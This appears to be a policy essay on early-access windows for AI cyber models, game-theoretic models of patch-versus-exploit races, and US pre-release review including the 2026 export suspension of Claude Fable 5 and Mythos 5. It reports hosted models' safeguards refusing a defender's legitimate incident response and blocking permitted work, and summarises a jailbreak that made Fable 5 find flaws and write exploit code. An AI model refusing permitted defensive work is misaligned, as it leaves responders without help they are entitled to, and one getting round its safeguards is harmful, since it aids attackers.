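Neither approach supplies the people needed to fix the flaws the models find. Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse dating from July 2026, is one attempt to organise that work. A clearinghouse can gather reports from several finders, merge duplicates and send each flaw once to whoever can fix it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) lists Gold Eagle among the coordinated repair efforts the company has supported, but gives no count of repairs. The post also announces a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source security. Credits pay for use of the model, so they help most where a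 maintainer already has time to review the patches it suggests.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a broader case for using the time before a capability spreads. She starts by observing that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later.

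Misuse requires a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to attack a power grid needs a model good enough for the job, whether or not a better one exists. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb requires less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

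She therefore argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks that if the aim is to do this indefinitely, the controls will become more invasive and less effective over time.

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In cybersecurity, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators about coming threats and helping them change their practices. She would also encourage companies to build the best models into widely used defensive software, and have governments plan for recovery from a major attack. These are sketches, as she says she is not an expert in cybersecurity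 or biosecurity. Early access to a model helps directly with the software, but training staff and planning for recovery can begin without it.

Biological defenses can't be deployed as quickly as a software patch, which millions of machines can install overnight. Toner's examples of such defenses include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Some of these could start within months, but a universal flu vaccine would need research, clinical trials and factories, which normally take years. A laboratory with early access to a model might shorten the research without shortening the trials much. If open models trail frontier models by only a few months, the slower defenses will not be ready in time unless work on them begins before the dangerous model exists.

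Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is forecasting, because the earlier people see a particular capability coming, the sooner they can start preparing. She cites OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and concludes that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The other is to slow the spread of capabilities a little, for instance by keeping frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent.

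Some people have argued to Toner that defenders with the newest models can hold off attackers with older ones. She thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. The Glasswing figures support her caution, because access to a very capable model has not cleared the backlog of patches. She also acknowledges that the buffer could be too short. A new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might find it extremely hard to change their practices. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

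### When defenders have to wait

Early access also leaves out many defenders. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, when Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A small membership can still protect many people who use shared software. If Microsoft repairs Windows, for example, a hospital can install the patch without using the model. But that patch won't fix a mistake in how the hospital set up its network, or help its staff investigate a break-in.

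During the July 2026 break-in, hosted models refused Hugging Face's requests, and it turned to GLM 5.2. A filter may treat attack commands the same way whether an investigator is studying them or an attacker wants to use them. Hugging Face could already use the hosted models for other work, so the obstacle was their safeguards, not a delayed release. But during an incident, a refusal can hinder a responder as much as having no access.

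The obvious remedy is to give more defenders access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), responders can apply for Defense Access as individuals or organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Teams that attack systems with the owner's permission need Red Team Access, which Anthropic aims to decide on within two weeks. A more permissive tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review those applicants.

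Anthropic tested these tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. Without membership, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, ETV Bharat reports. With Defense Access they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, and with Red Team Access they blocked none. The test did not measure how often Defense Access lets a responder analyse records that contain the same commands as these operations, but Anthropic warns members to expect some refusals of permitted work.

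Even a two-day wait for approval is long during a break-in. Members who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. A security firm that wants to use the programme to investigate incidents for clients needs separate approval, which takes about a week. Applicants for Defense Access must also attest to controls such as regularly replacing the keys their software uses to log in, and a company that has just lost control of its credentials may be unable to attest to them. The programme is therefore most useful to responders who joined before the attack.

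A developer could offer emergency access to defenders who lack early access. It could staff a contact point around the clock, open a temporary account that accepts attack records, and keep logs for later review. Since attackers might pose as victims, a national incident-response team that knows the applicant could confirm the emergency. The developer could also limit what the account returns. Anthropic already does this with Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive findings and suggested fixes, but they cannot prompt the model directly.

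Some defenders may prefer to run a vetted model themselves, so that they need nobody's permission to use it during an attack. They would choose an open-weight model in advance, test it on records of old attacks and keep it ready on their own hardware. Evidence from the attack would then stay in-house, whereas Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data. A self-hosted model may be weaker than the best hosted ones, and a large one needs expensive machines. But another copy of a model adds almost no risk when its weights are already public. Giving selected defenders the unpublished weights of a frontier model would be much more dangerous, because a single leak could make them available to everyone before the delay was due to end.

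The Hugging Face case shows that safeguards can obstruct a defender during a real attack, and that responders could use an open-weight model to analyse the records. Nobody ran the same investigation with a frontier model that cooperated, so it is unclear how much the refusals delayed the work or whether a stronger model would have found more. The case also doesn't show how common the problem is. Hugging Face runs a library of open models, so it was unusually well placed to find a substitute, and a hospital might not have had one. Researchers could learn more by giving the records of several past intrusions to hosted models, with and without special access, and to self-hosted ones, then comparing the refusals, the errors and the time each investigation took.

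## How long an early-access window should last

A developer that gives defenders a head start also has to decide when to end it. If it opens the model to everyone too soon, defenders will still be working on their repairs. If it waits too long, everyone outside the programme goes without a useful tool, and attackers may find a different model anyway. Software companies have long faced a similar choice when someone reports a flaw in their products, and two economic models from July 2026 adapt the analysis of that choice to AI.

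### The deadline for a software flaw

Under responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw gives the vendor an agreed period to write a patch before making the flaw public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long this protected period should last. In the model, a social planner, representing a public body such as the coordination centre CERT/CC, sets the period to keep the total cost to society low. The vendor then chooses when to release its patch.

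The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, presumably because its customers bear much of the cost of an attack. The planner therefore shortens the period before disclosure so that the vendor patches sooner, and sometimes the patch comes out on the day of disclosure. Giving the vendor longer does not always produce a better patch. If some users have a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature, the planner can shorten the period further, though this may harm users without one.

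Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Oracle's Gambit* that a 90-day deadline, with a possible 30-day extension, became the industry norm. They argue that a deadline protects users under three conditions: attackers do not already know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before they find it, and users install the patch before anyone can turn it into an attack. AI makes all three less likely to hold. Different people can now use AI agents to find the same flaw cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

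Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, added an attacker who must spend effort to search for flaws. Disclosure can be the best policy only if searching takes little effort, because the attacker would then have struck anyway and the patch at least protects the users who install it. If searching takes a lot of effort, an announcement may reveal a flaw that was not worth looking for. Landolt and colleagues expect AI to reduce the effort towards zero. They think defenders will then have a head start only while their model is better than the attackers', and that the AI developer decides how long that lasts.

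### A race between patch and exploit

Landolt and colleagues describe the decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer moves first by choosing *W*, the number of weeks only the defender has the new model. If *W* is zero, both sides get the model at the same time. The developer can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model for all 48 weekly rounds of the game.

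The defender and the attacker race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Once the patch ships, the attacker can build an exploit from it without searching for the flaw.

Each side can attempt one step on one flaw per week. The attempt succeeds with probability κ (kappa), which depends on the step and on which model that side has. If it fails, that side can try again the next week, so a step takes 1/κ weeks on average. Shipping a tested patch always succeeds and takes one week.

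Nobody has measured these probabilities. Landolt and colleagues got them from a panel of five personas, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1: a defensive specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The personas estimated κ for five models from benchmark results and the developers' own reports. Their averages for the two newest were:

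| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The panel thought Mythos Preview had improved much more at attack than at defence. Its weekly chance of writing an exploit was almost double that of Opus 4.6, while its chance of writing a patch was less than a third higher.

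Adding up the average times for each step shows why the order of access matters. With Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks to produce an exploit for a single flaw. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks to ship a patch. The same sums for each policy, leaving out exploits built from patches, give:

| Policy | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
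|---|---|---|
| Public release | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Early access, while the window lasts | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Embargo | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The attacker finishes about three weeks ahead of the defender under public release, and about a week and a half ahead under an embargo. The defender finishes first only with early access. The main claim of Landolt and colleagues is that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, and gain little when both sides get better models together.

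They call equal improvement a "Red Queen's race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changed, going from −13.79 to −13.22. (One unit is the damage from exploiting a flaw for a week when nobody has installed the patch.)

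Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps, but the lead also depends on the panel's judgement that newer models have improved more at attack than at defence. The panel estimated that with GPT-4o, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks on average, and the attacker would have an exploit after about 39. The attacker takes the lead only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

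### Where the 24 weeks come from

A longer window helps the defender but costs the developer something, such as lost sales. Landolt and colleagues write the developer's payoff as

U(W) = u(W) − cW

Here *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare with a window of *W* weeks, and *c* is the loss from each week of delay. They also need to know how quickly users install patches. An industry report put the average time to repair a flaw in the software sector at 63 days, so they assume that the share of users who have installed a patch rises steadily and reaches 100% nine weeks after the patch ships.

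For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. It lowers the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. The defender's welfare is 3.48 units higher, and the penalty for delay is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units. A longer window would add little, because the gain was only 3.75 units when Landolt and colleagues kept the attacker at Opus 4.6's level. With a single flaw, the best window is 12 rounds.

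The paper tests these results by varying the panel's estimates at random, 150 times for each step from one model to the next. Early access beat both public release and an embargo in 80% to 95% of these trials. The share was highest for Mythos Preview, where the best window for a single flaw was usually between 9 and 15 weeks. The paper therefore makes a stronger case for having some window than for any particular length.

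The length depends heavily on *c*, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.05, which is among the values for which a window of intermediate length is best. A higher value would shorten the window. They also warn that their conversion of rounds into days is approximate and untested against any real release. The similarity between 168 days and the six months for which Anthropic ran Glasswing as a separate programme therefore means little.

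The best window also depends on the number of flaws. It doubled when the number went from one to two. The calculation becomes unmanageable with more than about three flaws, and Anthropic's scans found thousands. Nobody can extrapolate the pattern that far, because real defenders work on many flaws in parallel.

Some of the inputs look optimistic. If installation rises steadily to 100% over nine weeks, the average user waits about 32 days, half of the 63 days that the assumption is meant to match. The five personas also run on the same model and are likely to share its mistakes, so their disagreements probably understate the uncertainty. The defender in the game can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the defender's strength, though they also overstate the threat by assuming an attacker who cares only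 about doing damage.

The sensitivity tests suggest that testing and writing patches faster would help defenders most. The attacker's skill at building exploits from patches had the least effect on defenders' welfare. If users finished installing a patch within about two weeks, attackers would stop building exploits from patches altogether.

The most important assumption for a real release is that the attacker cannot obtain a substitute during the window. The attacker in this game has only the old model until week *W*, even if rivals publish similar models or thieves steal the new one.

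### When attackers can find a substitute

Commey drops that assumption. During the window, selected defenders have the model and put protections in place, while sophisticated attackers look for another way to get the same capability. The window succeeds if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

The calculation uses three quantities:

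- μ (mu) is the rate at which selected defenders finish deploying protection, so their average time is 1/μ.
- λS (lambda-S) is the rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute, so their average time is 1/λS.
- τ (tau) is the length of the window.

Commey assumes that both rates are constant and that the two processes are independent. The chance that the defenders finish during a very short interval *dt* around time *t* is then μe^(−μt) *dt*, and the chance that the attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λS·t). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

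∫ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λS·t) dt = μ/(μ+λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the term in brackets is the chance that somebody has finished by the end of the window.

For illustration, Commey sets μ at 2.5 a year and λS at 0.95 a year. On average, then, deployment takes about 146 days and finding a substitute takes a little over a year. For a 90-day window, τ is 90/365 = 0.247 years and μ + λS is 3.45. The fraction is 0.725 and the bracket is 0.573, so the chance of success is about 42%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

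| Window | Defenders finish first | Attackers find a substitute first | Neither by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| 30 days | 18% | 7% | 75% |
| 90 days | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 168 days | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 year | 70% | 27% | 3% |

Kimi K3's hosted period lasted eleven days, but it was open to everyone, so defenders had no exclusive access. The US government's review period lasts thirty days, which would give defenders a head start only if they had the model during the review. The usual disclosure deadline for a software flaw is ninety days.

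Short windows fail mostly because defenders run out of time. For very short windows, the chance of success is roughly μτ, and λS hardly matters. In the 90-day case, doubling the speed of deployment would raise the chance from 42% to 65%, while halving the rate at which attackers find substitutes would raise it only to 44%. A developer that plans a short window can therefore achieve more by helping defenders test and ship patches than by making substitutes harder to get.

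The attackers' speed matters more when the window is long. Even without a time limit, the defenders win only 72% of the time at these rates. If attackers needed four months on average, a 90-day window would succeed 34% of the time and a one-year window 45%. Four months is the low end of the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK government's AI Security Institute found for open models in cyber tests. Commey cites this figure but cautions that the gap between two release dates is not the time a particular attacker needs to get a substitute working. In one of the paper's more extreme examples, with μ at 0.5 and λS at 4, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

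Assuming defenders finish at a constant rate probably overstates the benefit of the shortest windows, because it allows some defenders to finish on the first day. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender needs at least four weeks to find a flaw and then patch, test and ship the fix, so an 11-day window would produce no patches. With the panel's figures for Mythos Preview, the chance of shipping a patch for a given flaw is about 4% within four weeks and about 75% within 12 weeks, and users would then still have to install it.

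### Whom a restriction delays

Selected defenders are a small part of the public that a restriction affects. Commey gives the remaining defenders, such as small firms and volunteer maintainers, their own rate of finding substitutes, λD. If sophisticated attackers have a higher rate, λS, withholding the model delays these defenders more than it delays the attackers. This could easily happen, because a state agency may be able to steal weights or distil a hosted model by training another one on its answers, while a hospital would do neither.

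With the illustrative rates, the attackers wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute and the defenders, at 0.70 a year, about 1.43 years. The defenders would still find one first about 42% of the time. To compare the two groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each spends with the capability, giving less weight to later years. The total is λ/(ρ(λ+ρ)), where ρ (rho) is the discount rate, set at 0.35 a year. It comes to 2.09 years for the attackers and 1.90 for the defenders, so restriction gives the attackers an advantage of about two months.

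Whether the developer should publish the weights also depends on how much publication adds to what each group would have had anyway. Publication raises the chance that a group has the capability at time *t* from 1 − e^(−λt) to 1, so it adds *q*e^(−λt), where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. If the model is equally useful to all three groups, publication after one year adds 39% of its full value for sophisticated attackers, 50% for defenders, and nearly 100% for casual misusers, who would hardly ever find a substitute themselves.

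Publication could help defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers and still do more harm than good, because it also gives the capability to many people who could not otherwise get it. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey gives an example in which attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publication still helps attackers more because the model is five times as useful to them.

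In a simplified version of the model, Commey looks for the value of λS, the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, above which publishing the weights is better than controlling access permanently. Such a value does not always exist, because control is better at any rate if casual misuse or irreversible harm is severe enough, and publication is better even at low rates if the benefits of wide access are large enough.

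If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, the developer can justify the restriction only if it prevents enough other misuse to outweigh what defenders lose.

### Comparing four policies

Commey also compares four complete policies: permanent controlled access, a window for defenders followed by publishing the weights with safeguards, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score combines the benefits of access, the harm from attackers and casual misusers, and a one-off penalty for irreversible losses.

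With the illustrative values, the early-access window scores −1.067, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

The defenders' race accounts for less than half of that length. Their chance of finishing first is already 70% after one year and only about 72% after 1.72 years. The extra months help mainly by postponing casual misuse and the irreversible harm of publishing. In this calculation, then, the window serves both as temporary controlled access and as a head start for defenders.

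Of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions described earlier, the window is best in 31.3%, immediate publication with safeguards in 43.6%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares change considerably with the ranges Commey allows for the assumptions, so someone could do much to support either controlled access or safeguarded publication by choosing the ranges. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrower, but in 32.3% when they are wider, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%.

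Other inputs also affect the results more than the attackers' speed does. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the attackers' speed range, but from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of wider access increase. The share for safeguarded publication rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as each additional defender becomes more useful to the others. Many of the early-access window's 642 wins are also narrow, with 118 by less than 0.01, compared with a median margin of 0.227 across all policies.

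These results assume that everyone can use published weights immediately, which is unrealistic for the largest models. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI processors) for running Kimi K3. When Commey adds a delay between downloading the weights and using them effectively, publishing immediately with safeguards is better than the early-access window only if defenders get the model working sooner than sophisticated attackers do.

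### How the models differ

| | Landolt and colleagues | Commey |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the policy | A developer that weighs defenders' welfare against its own cost of delay | A social planner |
| Attackers during the window | Keep the previous model | May find a substitute at any time |
| Defenders | One defender, working step by step | A selected group, then a wider population |
| End of the window | Attackers get the new model | The developer publishes the weights with safeguards |
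| Casual misuse | Not included | Included |
| Source of the main inputs | GPT-5.1 personas and industry repair data | Illustrative values |

Landolt and colleagues show in more detail why defenders need time, while Commey shows how they can lose the benefit of it. The two can be combined into a rough estimate. At Commey's illustrative rate, attackers would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, which would close the capability gap before the window ended. If attackers needed four months on average, the chance would be about 75%. A shorter window would lose less of its protection to substitutes but leave more repairs unfinished.

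Both models leave out the main lesson of Arora, Telang and Xu, that a deadline changes how hard people work. The defender in *The Oracle's Gambit* always acts to limit the damage, and Commey's μ stays the same however long the window lasts. Real organisations may put off repairs if they know they have six months. If so, lengthening the window would protect users less than either model predicts, and a shorter one with a firm end date might produce more patches.

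A real developer may also choose a different length from the one that is best for society. Landolt and colleagues point out that it could end the window too early, since the developer itself bears the losses from delay. Commey adds that a company could restrict a model for too long because controlled access brings in subscriptions and keeps customers dependent on the company. It could also publish too early to undercut a competitor, if other people would bear the harm from misuse.

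Neither model has received much outside scrutiny. CISPA, the German research centre where three of the four authors work, lists *The Oracle's Gambit* as a paper for GameSec, a conference on game theory and security, dated 26 October 2026. Commey's paper is a preprint, revised to include evidence up to the end of September. The only published response to either seems to be from Commey, who lists attackers' independent access to substitutes among the things missing from Landolt and colleagues' model.

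### What nobody has measured

Commey names six quantities that a release decision would need and that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to obtain one that they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long defenders take to get from access to tested protection that is actually in use
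- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much useful security work wider access would add, and whether the capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive records can stay under the defender's control

The developer's cost of delay also belongs on the list because it largely determines the 24-week result. Developers could estimate it from their own sales but have a commercial reason to keep it private.

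Until such measurements exist, a date chosen in advance is largely a guess. Commey proposes tying the window to milestones, such as tested patches, a stated number of protected systems, and help for organisations that could not otherwise deploy the fixes. The developer would also reconsider after events such as the release of comparable weights abroad or a sharp fall in the cost of running a model. A developer that relied on milestones alone could delay release indefinitely by setting them too high, so it would also need a deadline.

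Early-access programmes could supply some of the missing data. For each flaw, a developer could record when the defender received the model, confirmed the flaw and shipped a patch, and what share of machines had installed the patch after one, two and three months. Anthropic's published counts for Glasswing include patches but not installations. Adding installation data would allow a first estimate of μ from a real window, though λS would be harder to estimate because attackers seldom reveal when they obtained a model.

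## Government review before release

A developer can shorten its own early-access window whenever the delay becomes too expensive. A government can add a delay the developer would not have chosen, either by asking for it or by using a legal power. The US government did both in 2026.

### Four ways to add time

Under a voluntary testing agreement, the developer gives a government laboratory access to the model before launch. The testers run their own experiments and report back, and the developer decides what to fix and when to release. Testing delays the release only if the developer chooses to wait for the results.

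In a requested stagger, officials ask the developer to give some users access to the model before others. The developer can legally refuse, but may not want to offend a government that regulates it and buys its products.

Under a licence requirement, the developer needs official permission to supply the model to certain people. Those people must wait until officials grant a licence or withdraw the requirement. Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, work this way.

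A statutory waiting period bars a developer by law from releasing a model until a set number of days after submitting it for review. The developer and the government both know the maximum length of the wait in advance.

| Route | US example | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Agreements with five laboratories | In use |
| Requested stagger | Executive order of June 2026 | In use, but voluntary |
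| Licence or export order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed and withdrawn in June 2026 |
| Statutory waiting period | American AI Security Act | A bill in Congress |

### Testing agreements with five laboratories

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as expanded collaborations.

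CAISI can test these companies' models before and after public release. Developers may also supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards, which matters most before an open-weight release.

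CAISI has few resources for this work. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

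Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved in supervising the centre, and that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to one of the president's offices. Some critics fear that politics could now influence the centre's findings, or that the centre might soften them to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, and a developer's launch date could then depend partly on the developer's relations with the White House.

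### The executive order of June 2026

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models".

A model is covered if its advanced cyber capabilities reach a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in consultation with other officials. The order does not give a numerical threshold, and the process for measuring models against the threshold is classified. The definition considers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

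For a developer that takes part, the framework adds these steps before a public launch:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.
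4. The partners use the model before the public does, for a period that the order does not specify.

The public may wait much longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A full 30-day review followed by a 60-day partner stage would take 90 days. But the review could add no delay if the developer had already planned a month of its own tests, because government testers could use the model during the same month.

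An earlier plan allowed 90 days for the review alone, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but it is short for the research on social effects that Solaiman estimated would take weeks or months.

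The order gives the government no power to block a launch. Section 3 rules out using its provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If testers found a serious fault on the 29th day, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not require it to. The order also gives developers no right to sue if the government takes longer than it should.

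Mondaq expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. This pressure probably works best on large companies that sell to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of several companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

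The review can also give the government a head start on defense. Agencies could use the 30 days to look for flaws in their own systems. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. But 30 days is a short time for repairs. At Commey's illustrative rates, defenders have only about an 18% chance of finishing first in that time.

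### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the ban covered the company's foreign employees and that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department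 had sent the letter.

The ban covered people inside the country because US export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export", even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. A company whose software sent requests to Fable 5 automatically could lose the service even if all its staff were American. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the ban the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

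The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

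If these results are right, the bypass added little risk, because an attacker could have switched to another model on the day of the suspension and lost almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but other laboratories could repeat its test if they had the Amazon report. The result applies only to this bypass and does not show that Mythos 5 itself added little risk, since Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws.

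On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The Glasswing partners had lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and many of the foreign partners for longer.

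Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fox Business could not determine which changes had persuaded officials. A letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters and reported by the broadcaster DW, said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for research.

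The executive order's ban on preclearance limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so Lutnick's word "approve" need not conflict with the ban. A developer can complete a voluntary review, launch its model and still receive an export order. Something close to this happened to Fable 5. Anthropic had worked with the US government and the UK's testers before the launch, and external and internal teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards.

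Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. It also warned that if the government recalled every model with one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That warning is plausible, because Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Still, officials who had just learned of a jailbreak could not know immediately how narrow it was. A temporary order with a short deadline for a technical review would have given them time to find out.

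The suspension worked because Anthropic hosted both models. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the letter three days later would have come too late to stop people from using them.

### The GPT-5.6 stagger

OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 without a comparable export order. It limited the model to vetted partners in late June 2026 and opened it to the public on 9 July. According to *Politico: США попросили компании ограничить тестирование ИИ в Британии*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the White House had demanded that government-approved organisations receive a new OpenAI model first. Sources it cites linked the demand to concerns about the safety of the model's use. The article dates the demand to July and doesn't name the model, but GPT-5.6 is the most likely candidate.

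The partner stage lasted about two weeks at most. That is little time for repairs, though it might be enough for partners to find an obvious problem. OpenAI accepted the staggered release but warned against making such an arrangement permanent. The administration had not yet finished its framework, so it had no settled rules on who should qualify as a partner or when the stage should end. If officials make the same request for each new model, an exception can become a standing requirement without a vote in Congress or a ruling that a developer could challenge.

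### Testing in the US before the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models before release, under voluntary arrangements with their developers. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

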